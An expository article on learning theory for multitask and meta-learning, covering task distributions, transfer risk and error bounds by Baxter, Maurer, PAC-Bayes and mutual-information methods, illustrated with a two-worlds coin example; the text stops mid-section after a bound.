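# Learning from many tasks: how differences between tasks enter the error bounds of multitask and meta-learners

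## Tasks, task distributions and what counts as an error

In multitask learning and meta-learning, a machine learning algorithm trains on several related problems so that what it learns from some of them helps with the rest. *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task* (Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of software that recognises a person's friends in photographs. One person may not supply enough pictures to train an accurate model, but the problem has much the same structure from person to person, and a system that trains on many people's albums can exploit that. Theorists try to prove upper limits on the error of such systems. These limits depend on how much the problems differ, and the differences sometimes hurt and sometimes help.

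### Two levels of sampling

Ordinary learning theory deals with a single problem. An unknown probability distribution $P$ generates pairs $(x,y)$, say an image and its correct label. The learner sees $m$ such pairs and picks a hypothesis $h$, a rule that predicts $y$ from $x$. Its error is the expected loss on a fresh pair,

$$\mathrm{er}_P(h)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(h(x),y)],$$

where the loss $\ell$ scores how bad a prediction is. A *task* is one such problem, and for the purposes of the theory it is simply the distribution $P$. Telling the letter A from every other character is one task; telling B from every other character is another.

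The standard model of many tasks comes from Jonathan Baxter. Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, places the learner in an *environment*: the set of all possible tasks, together with a probability distribution $Q$ over that set. $Q$ is the *task distribution*, and it governs which tasks turn up. In a face-recognition environment, nearly all of its weight sits on face-recognition tasks. Data then arrive in two steps:

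1. Nature draws $n$ tasks $P_1,\dots,P_n$ independently from $Q$.
2. From each $P_i$ it draws $m$ examples independently.

The learner receives the resulting table, with one row of $m$ examples per task, and never observes $Q$ or the $P_i$ directly. Extra columns give information about each task and extra rows give information about $Q$, which is why Baxter's main theorem requires a minimum number of each.

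Examples in the same row are independent given their task, but when the task is unknown, the first example is evidence about the second. *Generalization Bounds For Meta-Learning* (2021) models this dependence with a mixture over whole rows. The probability of a set $A$ of possible rows is $\mathbb E_{P\sim Q}[P^m(A)]$, which is its probability under $m$ draws from one task, averaged over tasks. When $m=1$, the mixture is the *average data distribution*, the distribution of a single example whose task is unknown. Sloman, Caprio and Kaski (2025) call it the barycenter in *Epistemic Errors of Imperfect Multitask Learners When Distributions Shift*.

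Terminology varies a good deal between papers. Aliakbarpour and colleagues call $Q$ a "metadistribution", and *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) calls it a "meta distribution". *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2021) and *Federated Domain Generalization* (2023) call it a "hyper-distribution". The last three papers also use "domain" where Baxter uses "task". "Environment" is easy to misread because it means $Q$, or the pair containing $Q$, in Baxter's tradition, but is also a common name for a single $P$, as *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (2017) notes. "Task distribution" also has two meanings. Konobeev, Kuzborskij and Szepesvári use it for a single $P$ in *A Distribution-Dependent Analysis of Meta-Learning* (2021), while Sloman and colleagues use it for $Q$.

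### Two worlds of coins

Let a task be a coin and an example be one toss of it. There is no input $x$; the outcome $y$ is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. In world 1 every coin is fair. In world 2 half of the coins always land heads and the other half always land tails.

Tossing a thousand coins once each and pooling the results gives about five hundred heads in either world. Tossing more coins once each would not help tell the worlds apart, because the average data distribution is the same in both. But one toss of a coin reveals the results of all its later tosses in world 2 and gives no information about them in world 1.

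A toss of a random coin has variance 1/4 in both worlds. This variance is the sum of the average variance within a coin and the variance, from coin to coin, of the probability of heads. In world 1 the whole 1/4 is within coins, while in world 2 it is all between them. So if task variability means the between-coin variance, it is zero in world 1 and as large as it can be for coins in world 2.

A second way to measure such differences is the *total variation distance* between two distributions, the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to any one event:

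$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,P')=\sup_{a}|P(a)-P'(a)|.$$

Total variation distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that never produce the same outcome. A fair coin is at distance 1/2 from a coin that always lands heads, and the always-heads and always-tails coins in world 2 are at distance 1 from each other. The two worlds are at distance 0 when compared through single tosses, but at distance $1-2^{1-m}$ when compared through rows of $m$ tosses of the same coin. The event that best separates them is that all $m$ tosses agree. This is certain in world 2 and has probability $2^{1-m}$ in world 1, where every coin is fair. Two tosses per coin give a distance of 1/2, and five give about 0.94.

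Theorists like this distance because it controls every bounded loss at once. If a loss lies between 0 and 1, its expected values under $P$ and $P'$ differ by at most $d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,P')$, since the expected loss is the average, over thresholds $t$ from 0 to 1, of the probability that the loss exceeds $t$. But total variation takes every event into account, including events that don't affect the loss of any available hypothesis. Wang and colleagues point out that it tends to be very large and is hard to estimate from finite samples.

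The coins also show why it matters to distinguish the rows of the table. Wang and colleagues review an error bound for $M$ tasks with $n$ examples each and observe that it generally gets worse when a single data set of $Mn$ examples replaces the separate tasks. A worse upper bound does not prove that pooling does harm. In world 2, however, pooling does do harm, because each coin is perfectly predictable on its own but the pooled tosses are as unpredictable as those of a fair coin.

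### The task distribution and the learner's beliefs about it

$Q$ is a fact about the world. A learner can also have its own probability distribution over what $Q$ might be. Bayesian papers use both, so the two are easy to confuse.

Baxter (1997), in *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Learning to Learn via Multiple Task Sampling*, uses a hierarchical Bayes model. A Bayesian learner facing one task starts from a prior, a distribution over the possible forms of the task. Usually the prior expresses only opinion, but when tasks are drawn from a distribution $Q$, the correct prior is $Q$ itself. Baxter (2020), in *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn*, an overview chapter dating from 1998, calls $Q$ an objective prior because one can sample from it. The learner does not know $Q$, so it starts with a distribution over a set of candidates for $Q$, called the *hyperprior*. After the source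 tasks, Bayes' rule turns the hyperprior into a *hyperposterior*, which supplies the prior for the next task.

In the coin example, the candidates are world 1 and world 2, and a natural hyperprior gives each probability 1/2. Suppose the learner sees two tosses of one coin and they agree. Agreement has probability 1 in world 2 and 1/2 in world 1, so the hyperposterior probability of world 2 rises to 2/3. After ten coins with two agreeing tosses each, this probability is 1024/1025. A single coin whose tosses disagree reduces it to 0. The true $Q$ does not change as the hyperposterior is updated. If the learner gets only one toss per coin, the hyperposterior stays at 1/2 even after a million coins, because both worlds assign the same probability to every possible set of results.

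All this works only if the true world is one of the candidates, which Baxter explicitly assumes. If every coin lands heads 60% of the time, a learner that considers only the two worlds will settle on world 1 and remain wrong.

Baxter also puts a price on not knowing $Q$. The loss is the extra information, measured in code length, that the learner needs to encode a new example of each task, beyond what someone who knew the true distribution of that task would need. Suppose each task has $a$ parameters of its own and all tasks share another $b$, as when many classifiers use a common set of features. For a fixed number $n$ of tasks and a growing number $m$ of examples, the total loss per task behaves like

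$$\frac{\log m}{2}\left(a+\frac{b}{n}\right).$$

For a learner that knew $Q$ from the start, the expression would be $\frac{\log m}{2}\,a$. With $a=10$ and $b=1000$, the bracket is 1010 for a learner with one task, 20 with a hundred tasks and 11 with a thousand. When many tasks share $Q$, most of the increase from not knowing it disappears, but the contribution of the 10 parameters specific to each task remains.

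### Three learners and how to judge them

A *multitask learner* outputs one hypothesis $h_i$ for each task it trained on, and its error is the average $\frac1n\sum_i \mathrm{er}_{P_i}(h_i)$ over fresh examples of those same tasks. This definition does not require $Q$, since the list of tasks can be fixed in advance. In the photograph example, this learner is used for the people whose albums it trained on.

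A *meta-learner* is judged on a new target task. The source tasks and the target task are all drawn from $Q$, and the learner gets a few examples from the target task before it has to predict. Rather than a finished classifier, it carries over something from the source tasks that makes the next classifier easier to learn, such as a set of facial features or a good prior.

The third learner must predict on a new task without any labelled examples from it, a problem known as domain generalization. Wang and colleagues give the example of a classifier that trains on sketches, cartoons and paintings and must then classify photographs. In some versions the learner gets unlabelled inputs from the new task, and the method of *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* assumes that these inputs alone provide some information about which task it is.

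In world 2, a multitask learner that has seen one toss of each coin can forecast all their later tosses perfectly. A meta-learner that knows it is in world 2 can do the same for a new coin after one toss. The learner with no examples can do no better than even odds, although every coin is perfectly predictable. In world 1, none of the three can do better than even odds.

### Transfer risk

The usual yardstick for a meta-learner is its *transfer risk*, the expected loss on a new task after the learner has seen a few examples of it. Write $\mathbf z$ for the source data, $S$ for the $k$ examples of the new task, and $A(\mathbf z,S)$ for the hypothesis that the learner $A$ produces from both. Then

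$$R(A,\mathbf z)=\mathbb E_{P\sim Q}\;\mathbb E_{S\sim P^k}\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell\big(A(\mathbf z,S)(x),\,y\big)\big].$$

The outer expectation is over tasks $P$, the middle one is over the few examples $S$, and the inner one is over the test point $(x,y)$. This order matters because it means $S$ and $(x,y)$ are drawn from the same $P$, so $S$ can be informative about $y$.

When $k=0$, the middle expectation drops out and the hypothesis no longer depends on $P$. The other two expectations then combine into a single expectation over the average data distribution. A learner with no examples (and no unlabelled inputs) therefore has the same risk in any two worlds with the same average data distribution, however much their tasks vary.

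The worlds differ for a meta-learner with $k=1$. It forecasts a probability of heads, and its loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome.

| Forecast for the next toss, after one toss of a new coin | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Certain that the toss will repeat | 0.50 | 0 |
| Probability 3/4 that the toss will repeat | 0.3125 | 0.0625 |

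The best rule in one world is not the best in the other, so source data that reveal which world the learner is in are useful. The last row is the prediction rule that follows from Bayes' rule when the learner's hyperposterior still gives each world probability 1/2. The value of source data also depends on the loss. If the learner only had to predict heads or tails, with a loss of 1 for each wrong prediction, "repeat the last toss" would be optimal in both worlds, with errors of 1/2 and 0, and knowing which world it was in would not help.

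Published definitions differ slightly from this one. Konobeev and colleagues, who use the name transfer risk, hold all the data fixed, the target task's own examples included, so their version fluctuates with the luck of the sample; averaging over the target task's examples gives the nested expectation above. Baxter scores something else: a whole set $\mathcal H$ of hypotheses, by

$$\mathrm{er}_Q(\mathcal H)=\mathbb E_{P\sim Q}\Big[\inf_{h\in\mathcal H}\mathrm{er}_P(h)\Big].$$

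Baxter's $\mathrm{er}_Q(\mathcal H)$ uses the best hypothesis in $\mathcal H$ for each new task, rather than the one a learner would pick from a few examples. If $\mathcal H$ contains the forecasts 0, 1/2 and 1, then $\mathrm{er}_Q(\mathcal H)$ is 0 in world 2, even though a learner that has not yet tossed the coin has a loss of 0.25. So $\mathrm{er}_Q(\mathcal H)$ is a lower bound on the transfer risk of any learner that chooses from $\mathcal H$.

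Both are averages over tasks, so they can be low even when the error on some tasks is high. Baxter uses Markov's inequality to bound the share of such tasks. If $\mathrm{er}_Q(\mathcal H)$ is 0.05, at most a tenth of tasks can have a best error of 0.5 or more. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* instead measures the probability mass of tasks on which the error exceeds a threshold, which suits applications where good results on several easy tasks do not make up for failure on one.

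### Noise and reducible error

Some of the loss in the table is nobody's fault. If a coin lands heads with probability $p$ and the learner forecasts $f$, the expected squared loss is

$$p(1-p)+(f-p)^2.$$

The term $p(1-p)$ is noise, which remains even for a forecaster who knows $p$ exactly. The term $(f-p)^2$ is reducible error. In world 1 the coins are fair, so the noise is 0.25 and a forecast of 1/2 has no reducible error. In world 2 the same forecast also scores 0.25, but all of it is reducible.

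Sloman and colleagues bound only the reducible part of the error, which they call *epistemic error*. They define it as the total variation distance between the learner's predictive distribution and the target task. For a coin, this distance is $|f-p|$, the square root of the reducible squared loss. A learner that has perfectly matched the average data distribution forecasts 1/2 in both worlds, so its epistemic error is 0 for every coin in world 1 and 1/2 for every coin in world 2.

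Konobeev and colleagues also split the risk in two, but they define the parts differently. Their irreducible part is the variance of the outcome *given the data so far*, which no predictor using only those data can remove. In world 2, this variance is 0.25 before the first toss of a new coin, although the coin has no randomness in it and one toss would reduce the variance to 0. Konobeev and colleagues therefore count this 0.25 as irreducible, while Sloman and colleagues count it as epistemic error. Neither definition is wrong, but a bound on "reducible" error is hard to interpret without knowing which one its proof uses.

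In all of these definitions, the target task comes from the same $Q$ as the source tasks. A *task distribution shift* occurs when it comes from a different one. Suppose a learner has correctly inferred that it is in world 2 and then meets coins from world 1. It will forecast repeats with certainty and incur an average loss of 0.50 per toss, whereas a learner that ignored the past and forecast 1/2 would incur 0.25. This is a small example of negative transfer, in which training on the source tasks raises the error on the target. Checking the overall frequency of heads could not detect the change, because that frequency is one half in both worlds.

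## How many tasks and how many examples a learner needs

Assume for now that the target task comes from the same task distribution $Q$ as the source tasks. The $n$ source tasks may still be unusual for $Q$, and the $m$ examples of a task may be unusual for that task. Either can make the learner's loss on the source data lower than its loss on a new task. The difference between these two losses is the *generalization gap*, which theorists have bounded in several ways.

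### Baxter's theorem

The first general result is the main theorem of Baxter's *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*. It concerns $\mathrm{er}_Q(\mathcal H)$, the error of the best hypothesis in a set $\mathcal H$ on a new task, averaged over tasks drawn from $Q$. The learner starts with a family $\mathbb H$ of such sets and must pick one that suits $Q$. In face recognition, each set might contain all the classifiers that use one choice of facial features, and the family would have one set for every possible choice.

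Without knowing $Q$, the learner cannot compute $\mathrm{er}_Q(\mathcal H)$. It can compute the best fit to each row of source data, averaged over rows:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{er}}(\mathcal H)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\,\inf_{h\in\mathcal H}\,\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m \ell(h(x_{ij}),y_{ij}).$$

This number tends to be too low, because on each row it uses whichever hypothesis happens to fit those $m$ examples. The theorem gives conditions under which it is not too low by more than $\varepsilon$. Let losses lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the probability of failure that one is willing to accept. If

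$$n\ \ge\ \frac{256}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{8C^*}{\delta}\qquad\text{and}\qquad m\ \ge\ \max\left\{\frac{256}{n\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{8C_n}{\delta},\ \frac{64}{\varepsilon^2}\right\},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every set in the family satisfies $\mathrm{er}_Q(\mathcal H)\le\widehat{\mathrm{er}}(\mathcal H)+\varepsilon$.

The *capacities* $C^*$ and $C_n$ measure how much choice the learner has. $C^*$ is the length, for the worst possible $Q$, of the shortest list of sets such that every set in the family has nearly the same best errors as some set on the list. $C_n$ is the corresponding count for groups of $n$ hypotheses, one per task, that all come from a single $\mathcal H$. "Nearly the same" means within $\varepsilon/32$ on average.

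Capacity matters because a learner with many candidates will probably find one that fits the source data by luck. For a single candidate, the sample average approaches the true value as the sample grows. For a finite list, the bound adds up the probabilities that each candidate's average is far from its true value, which introduces the logarithm of the list's length. An infinite family can be approximated by a finite list. Since the guarantee covers every candidate at once, it covers the one the learner picks.

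The theorem is useful for showing how the requirements scale, but its constants are too large to be practical. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, it requires about 130,000 tasks and at least 6,400 examples of each, even if the family contains just one set, so that there is nothing to choose.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the error itself is small. Baxter points out that this depends on the family. If its only member is the set of all functions, the source tasks can't narrow the learner's choice of functions. If every set in it is too small to contain good solutions, the learner will estimate its error accurately, but the error will be large.

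### Learned features

Suppose each hypothesis consists of a feature map that all tasks share, followed by a small output layer for each task. Let the feature map have $b$ adjustable parameters and each output layer have $a$.

To approximate every group of $n$ hypotheses, one needs a list of feature maps once and a list of output layers $n$ times over. The lengths of these lists multiply, so their logarithms add, and $\ln C_n$ grows like $na+b$. The condition on $m$ divides this by $n$. The number of examples per task therefore scales as

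$$a+\frac bn,$$

the same expression that came out of Baxter's Bayesian analysis. $C^*$ involves only the feature map, so the number of tasks scales as $b$. With $a=100$ and $b=10{,}000$, and with constants and the dependence on $\varepsilon$ ignored, the requirements are as follows.

| Source tasks | Examples per task | Examples in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,100 | 10,100 |
| 100 | 200 | 20,000 |
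| 10,000 | 101 | 1,010,000 |

A multitask learner can learn a hundred tasks with about twice as much data in total as one task needs on its own, but the guarantee covers only those hundred tasks. A guarantee for new tasks requires the number of source tasks $n$ to be of order $b$, which here means 10,000 tasks. Once the features are learned, a new task needs about 100 examples instead of 10,100.

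If there is no feature map to learn, $b=0$ and extra tasks don't help. If the output layers are fixed in advance, $a=0$ and the number of examples needed per task falls as $1/n$. Baxter proves that the bound on examples per task never rises with the number of tasks, and gives a lower bound of the same form for features that take only the values 0 and 1. The guarantee that adding tasks never raises the bound covers only the gap. Forcing unrelated tasks to use the same features can raise the lowest loss that any hypothesis reaches, whatever the values of $n$ and $m$.

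For linear features, Aliakbarpour and colleagues determine exactly when sharing reduces the number of examples each task needs. Inputs have $d$ coordinates, a linear map reduces them to $r$, and each task has its own *halfspace* classifier, which splits the $r$-dimensional space in two with a flat boundary. With $r$ tasks or fewer, the data requirement is the same as for learning each task separately in $d$ dimensions, because the map can use one coordinate for each task's separate classifier, so the shared structure restricts nothing. With $n>r$ tasks, the number of examples per task scales as $r+dr/n$, which is $a+b/n$ with $a=r$ and $b=dr$.

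### Few tasks and few examples as separate errors

Later proofs keep the two causes of the gap apart. Maurer (2005), in *Algorithmic Stability and Meta-Learning*, starts from an identity. Let $A$ be the learning algorithm that a meta-learner produces from its source data, $A(S)$ the hypothesis that $A$ outputs when it gets a row $S$ of $m$ examples, and $\hat\ell(A,S)$ the average loss of $A(S)$ on the examples in $S$. Then the transfer risk is

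$$R(A)=\mathbb E_S\big[\hat\ell(A,S)\big]+\mathbb E_{P\sim Q}\,\mathbb E_{S\sim P^m}\big[\mathrm{er}_P(A(S))-\hat\ell(A,S)\big].$$

The expectation $\mathbb E_S[\hat\ell(A,S)]$ measures how well $A$ fits rows from new tasks. Each source row is one independent draw from the mixture over rows, so any bound from ordinary learning theory applies to this term, with whole rows in place of single examples. Its accuracy depends on $n$. The remaining term is ordinary overfitting within a task, which depends on $m$.

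**Stability.** Maurer controls both terms by asking how much the result changes when one deletes a piece of the data. Suppose that deleting a whole source task changes $\hat\ell(A,S)$ by at most $\beta'$ for any row $S$, and that deleting one example from $S$ changes the loss of $A(S)$ at any point by at most $\beta$. If losses lie between 0 and $M$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$R(A)\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\hat\ell(A,S_i)+2\beta'+(4n\beta'+M)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}+2\beta,$$

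where $S_1,\dots,S_n$ are the source rows. If no single task has much influence on $A$, then $A$ can't be closely tailored to the particular tasks in the sample.

For a version of regularized least-squares regression, Maurer shows that $\beta'$ is about $1/n$ and $\beta$ is about $1/m$. If these values are exact, with $M=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, then for 1,000 tasks with 100 examples each, the terms that depend on $n$ add up to 0.196 and the term $2\beta$ is 0.02. With 100,000 tasks, the terms that depend on $n$ shrink to 0.019, but $2\beta$ stays at 0.02 because only more examples per task can reduce it.

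**PAC-Bayes.** A PAC-Bayes bound (the letters stand for "probably approximately correct") applies to a learner that outputs a probability distribution over hypotheses and draws one from it to make a prediction. The learner fixes a prior $\pi$ over hypotheses before it sees the data and chooses a posterior $\rho$ afterwards. The bound on the gap grows with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*

$$D(\rho\|\pi)=\mathbb E_{h\sim\rho}\ln\frac{\rho(h)}{\pi(h)},$$

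which is zero when $\rho=\pi$ and large when $\rho$ concentrates on hypotheses that had little weight under $\pi$. A prior that already favours good hypotheses therefore saves data, and source tasks can supply one.

Pentina and Lampert (2013), in *A PAC-Bayesian Bound for Lifelong Learning*, turned this into a theory of meta-learning. Their learner starts with a hyperprior $\Pi_0$ over priors and, after the source tasks, forms a hyperposterior $\Pi$ that supplies the prior for a new task. Unlike Baxter's Bayesian learner, theirs doesn't have to use Bayes' rule or assume that the truth is among its candidates. The bound holds for every $\Pi$, so the learner can choose the $\Pi$ that minimizes the bound.

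Their proof passes through the true expected loss on the $n$ source tasks. One step compares the transfer risk with this quantity, treating tasks as the random sample. Another compares it with the measured loss, treating the examples as the random sample. Each step may fail with probability $\delta/2$. Amit and Meir (2018), in *Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory*, use the same two comparisons with a sharper tool and obtain, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

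$$R(\Pi)\le\widehat R(\Pi)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sqrt{\frac{D(\Pi\|\Pi_0)+\mathbb E_{\pi\sim\Pi}D(\rho_i\|\pi)+\ln\frac{2nm_i}{\delta}}{2(m_i-1)}}+\sqrt{\frac{D(\Pi\|\Pi_0)+\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}}{2(n-1)}}.$$

$R(\Pi)$ is the transfer risk with priors from $\Pi$, and $\widehat R(\Pi)$ is the average measured loss on the source tasks. Task $i$ has $m_i$ examples, and the learner forms the posterior $\rho_i$ from those examples and the prior $\pi$. With 1,000 tasks, 1,000 examples each, $D(\Pi\|\Pi_0)=5$, an average $D(\rho_i\|\pi)$ of 20 and $\delta=0.05$, the within-task term is 0.146 and the term for the number of tasks is 0.088.

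The newer bound improves on Pentina and Lampert's by putting the divergences under the square root. With a divergence of 50 and 1,000 examples per task, the divergence contributes 1.58 to their bound and 0.16 to the newer one. Since the loss can't exceed 1, a contribution of 1.58 makes their bound useless.

Amit and Meir apply a single-task bound to each source task separately, so $D(\Pi\|\Pi_0)$ appears in full in every task's term. If $a$ is the average $D(\rho_i\|\pi)$ and $b$ is $D(\Pi\|\Pi_0)$, the number of examples per task scales as $a+b$ rather than $a+b/n$. *Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes* (Zakerinia and Lampert, 2025) restates the standard multitask bound, which treats all source data jointly. This bound keeps the square root but includes $D(\Pi\|\Pi_0)$ only once for all the tasks, which restores $a+b/n$. It applies to the source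 tasks; a bound for a new task still needs a term for the number of tasks.

**Mutual information.** Jose and Simeone (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning and Applications*, measure how much the learner's output reveals about its data. The meta-learner uses all the source data $\mathbf z$ to pick a setting $U$, such as the starting weights for training on a new task. On a new task $P$, training with this setting on $m$ examples $S$ gives a hypothesis $W$. The average gap is then at most

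$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\,I(U;\mathbf z)}+\mathbb E_{P\sim Q}\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_P^2}{m}\,I(W;S\mid P)}.$$

$I$ is mutual information, which is zero for independent quantities. The constants $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma_P^2$ limit how much the loss varies from row to row and from example to example, and both can be set to 1/4 for losses between 0 and 1. If the meta-learner picks one of 1,024 settings, $I(U;\mathbf z)$ is at most $\ln 1024\approx6.9$, so with 1,000 tasks the term for the limited number of tasks is at most 0.059. The bound is an average over all possible source data, whereas the stability and PAC-Bayes bounds hold with high probability for the data at hand. The mutual-information bound can be infinite when $U$ is continuous and the data determine it exactly. For such cases, Jose and Simeone give a tighter version that measures the information between $U$ and one source row at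 a time.

The term in the bound that comes from having few examples per task disappears if the meta-learner splits each source task's examples, trains on some and measures the loss on the others. The held-out examples give an unbiased estimate of the loss, so there is no within-task overfitting to correct. Al-Shedivat, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On Data Efficiency of Meta-learning*, use stability to show the same difference between popular methods. MAML learns starting weights from which a few training steps suffice for a new task, and evaluates them on held-out examples. Its generalization gap vanishes as the number of tasks grows. The bound for Reptile, a similar method that uses the same examples for training and evaluation, keeps a term of order $1/m$.

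MAML may still need many examples per task even when the gap vanishes, because a vanishing gap means only that the measured loss is accurate. With two examples per task, that loss may be high. Al-Shedivat and colleagues found that larger training sets within each task consistently improved MAML's results on new tasks.

### Where task variability enters

Most of these bounds on the gap deliberately contain no measure of how much the tasks differ. Baxter's capacities refer to the worst possible $Q$, and Maurer's theorem holds for every $Q$, so neither can depend on the actual spread of tasks. The spread instead affects the loss that the learner can reach.

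For example, a meta-learner in either of the two worlds of coins could choose among the three forecasting rules compared earlier (always 1/2, a certain repeat, and a repeat with probability 3/4). It tosses each of $n$ source coins twice, applies the rules to the first toss and scores them on the second. A standard argument for choosing among three rules on held-out data bounds the gap by $\sqrt{\ln(3/\delta)/(2n)}$. With 1,000 coins and $\delta=0.05$, this bound is 0.045 in both worlds, even though the best rule has a loss of 0.25 in world 1 and 0 in world 2.

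Here the more varied world has the lower loss. But when the forecast uses no toss, variability accounts for all of the loss in world 2. The gap bound is the same whether variability lowers or raises the loss.

In the extreme case where $Q$ gives equal weight to every conceivable task, no algorithm beats any other on average, by the "no free lunch" theorem that Maurer recalls. The bounds still hold, so enough source tasks give a very precise estimate of the learner's expected error, but that error is no lower than the error of guessing.

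The PAC-Bayes bounds are a partial exception, because their terms $D(\rho_i\|\pi)$ are small only if one prior lies close to the posteriors of most tasks. Pentina and Lampert consider the case where priors and posteriors are normal distributions with unit variance in every direction. The divergence is then half the squared distance between their centres, so if the prior is centred at the average of the tasks' solutions, the average divergence is half the variance of those solutions. Greater spread raises the number of examples that each task needs, but the term still vanishes as $m$ grows.

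The constant $\sigma^2$ in the bound of Jose and Simeone is another exception, unless one replaces it by 1/4. Suppose the meta-learner chooses between always forecasting heads and always forecasting tails, and tests each choice on 25 tosses per coin. In world 1 the average loss on a coin stays close to 1/2, and $\sigma^2$ can be as small as 0.01. In world 2 the average loss on a coin is always 0 or 1, and $\sigma^2$ is 0.25. For the same amount of information, the part of the bound that comes from having few tasks is five times larger in world 2.

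A bound with an explicit relatedness term looks quite different. Take a single hypothesis $h$ that the learner does not adapt to the new task $P$. Because total variation distance limits how much the expected loss can change between two tasks,

$$\mathrm{er}_P(h)\ \le\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathrm{er}_{P_i}(h)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,P_i).$$

More examples don't change the average distance, and as the number of tasks grows, it converges to the mean distance from $P$ to a task drawn from $Q$, which is 1/2 in world 2. A forecaster that always predicts heads has an average loss of about 1/2 on a large sample of source coins, so the bound allows a loss of 1 on a new coin. The forecaster has this loss on a coin that always lands tails.

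The gap bounds are consistent with this because they concern the average over new coins, which is 1/2. A relatedness term protects against an individual task that differs from the rest, but it doesn't account for the adaptation that makes world 2 easy for a meta-learner. According to *Learning with Limited Samples* (Chen, Jose and colleagues, 2022), training one model on pooled tasks helps only if a single set of parameters works well for all of them, while meta-learning needs only a common training procedure that works across them.

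### How few examples per task can suffice

Baxter's conditions require enough examples to measure how well a hypothesis fits each task. Aliakbarpour and colleagues show that a meta-learner can find good features with far fewer. They again use a linear map from $d$ to $r$ dimensions followed by a halfspace for each task, and they assume that, with the right map, each task has a halfspace that classifies it perfectly. Then $r+2$ examples per source task are enough, but $r+1$ are too few no matter how many tasks there are.

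The threshold has a geometric reason. A halfspace in $r$ dimensions can produce any labelling of $r+1$ points in general position, so $r+1$ examples per task fit almost any map and don't help identify the right one. With $r+2$ examples, there may be no halfspace that fits, which is evidence against the map. The learner picks the map under which the most source tasks can be fitted. Similarly, in the coin example, it takes two tosses per coin to tell the two worlds apart.

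A simpler case shows why the learner needn't solve any of its source tasks. Let the map give each input a score, and let each task label as positive everything above its own cut-off. Two examples from the same task with different labels contradict a proposed score if the negative example ranks above the positive one. The learner can find a good score by counting these contradictions over many tasks, without locating any task's cut-off. The number of tasks scales as $d\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$. For $d=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is about 23,000 tasks with two examples each, ignoring constants.

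In general the number of tasks grows very quickly with $r$, as

$$d\,r^2\left(\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}\right)^{r+2}.$$

For $d=100$, $r=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is about 110 million tasks of four examples each. If each task can supply about 460 examples, the learner needs only on the order of 100 tasks, at least if it may output something other than a linear map. This second result also holds with noisy labels. The result for $r+2$ examples per task marks the limit of what is possible, but when more examples per task are available, collecting them usually means needing far fewer examples in total.

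Even once the map is known, fitting a halfspace to a new task takes roughly $r/\varepsilon^2$ examples, or 200 in this case. Four examples of a task can help to find the features, but they aren't enough to learn that task.

### Faster rates and bounds below 1

Most of the bounds so far shrink like one over the square root of the amount of data. When the measured loss is close to zero, a *fast-rate* bound shrinks like one over the amount of data itself. Such bounds compare the measured error $\hat p$ with the true error $p$ through

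$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat p\,|\,p)=\hat p\ln\frac{\hat p}{p}+(1-\hat p)\ln\frac{1-\hat p}{1-p}.$$

Suppose a theorem guarantees that the binary KL divergence between the measured error and the true error is at most 0.01. If the measured error is 0, the true error is at most 0.010, whereas the corresponding square-root bound gives 0.071. If the measured error is 0.3, the KL bound allows the true error to exceed it by 0.067 and the square-root bound by 0.071, so the KL bound is only slightly tighter.

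Until recently, fast-rate bounds for many tasks required the same number of examples from each. Zakerinia and Lampert show that the usual proof breaks down otherwise: the best rate it can give depends on the smallest task. Their replacement weights each task by its own number of examples,

$$\sum_{i=1}^n m_i\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat p_i\,|\,p_i)\ \le\ D+\ln\frac1\delta+\sum_{i=1}^n\ln\big(2\sqrt{m_i}\big),$$

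where $\hat p_i$ and $p_i$ are the measured and true errors on task $i$, and $D$ is the sum of $D(\Pi\|\Pi_0)$ and the tasks' average divergences from the prior. A task with few examples then no longer holds back the guarantee for a task with many. They extend the approach to meta-learning as well.

"Average error" is also ambiguous when tasks have different numbers of examples. Suppose one task has 10 examples and an error of 0.5, and another has 990 examples and an error of 0.1. The average is 0.3 if the tasks count equally, but 0.104 if they are weighted by their number of examples. Zakerinia and Lampert suggest weighting tasks equally when each task is a customer to satisfy, and weighting by examples when the aim is to make as few mistakes as possible overall.

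For deep networks, the older bounds were typically *vacuous*, meaning they allowed an error above 1. *From Low Intrinsic Dimensionality to Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds in Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Zakerinia, Ghobadi and Lampert, 2025) gives bounds below 1 by describing many networks with few numbers. Each task's weights are a fixed random starting point plus a combination of shared directions, and the learner trains both the directions and the combinations. One experiment uses a network with 21,840 weights on 30 variants of a handwritten-digit problem with shuffled pixels. Each task needs 400 numbers to reach 90% of the accuracy of ordinary training if the tasks are trained separately. Training them together takes 650 shared numbers plus 10 for each task, an average of $10+650/30\approx32$ per task, which has the same $a+b/n$ form as before but is measured on real networks.

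How much the number falls depends on the tasks. It fell from 1,500 to 36 for one set of image problems, but only from 300 to 167 for digit problems with permuted labels, where each task needed 50 numbers of its own. Zakerinia and colleagues expect no reduction for completely unrelated tasks.

Their basic theorem bounds the gap by

$$\sqrt{\frac{B\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2mn}},$$

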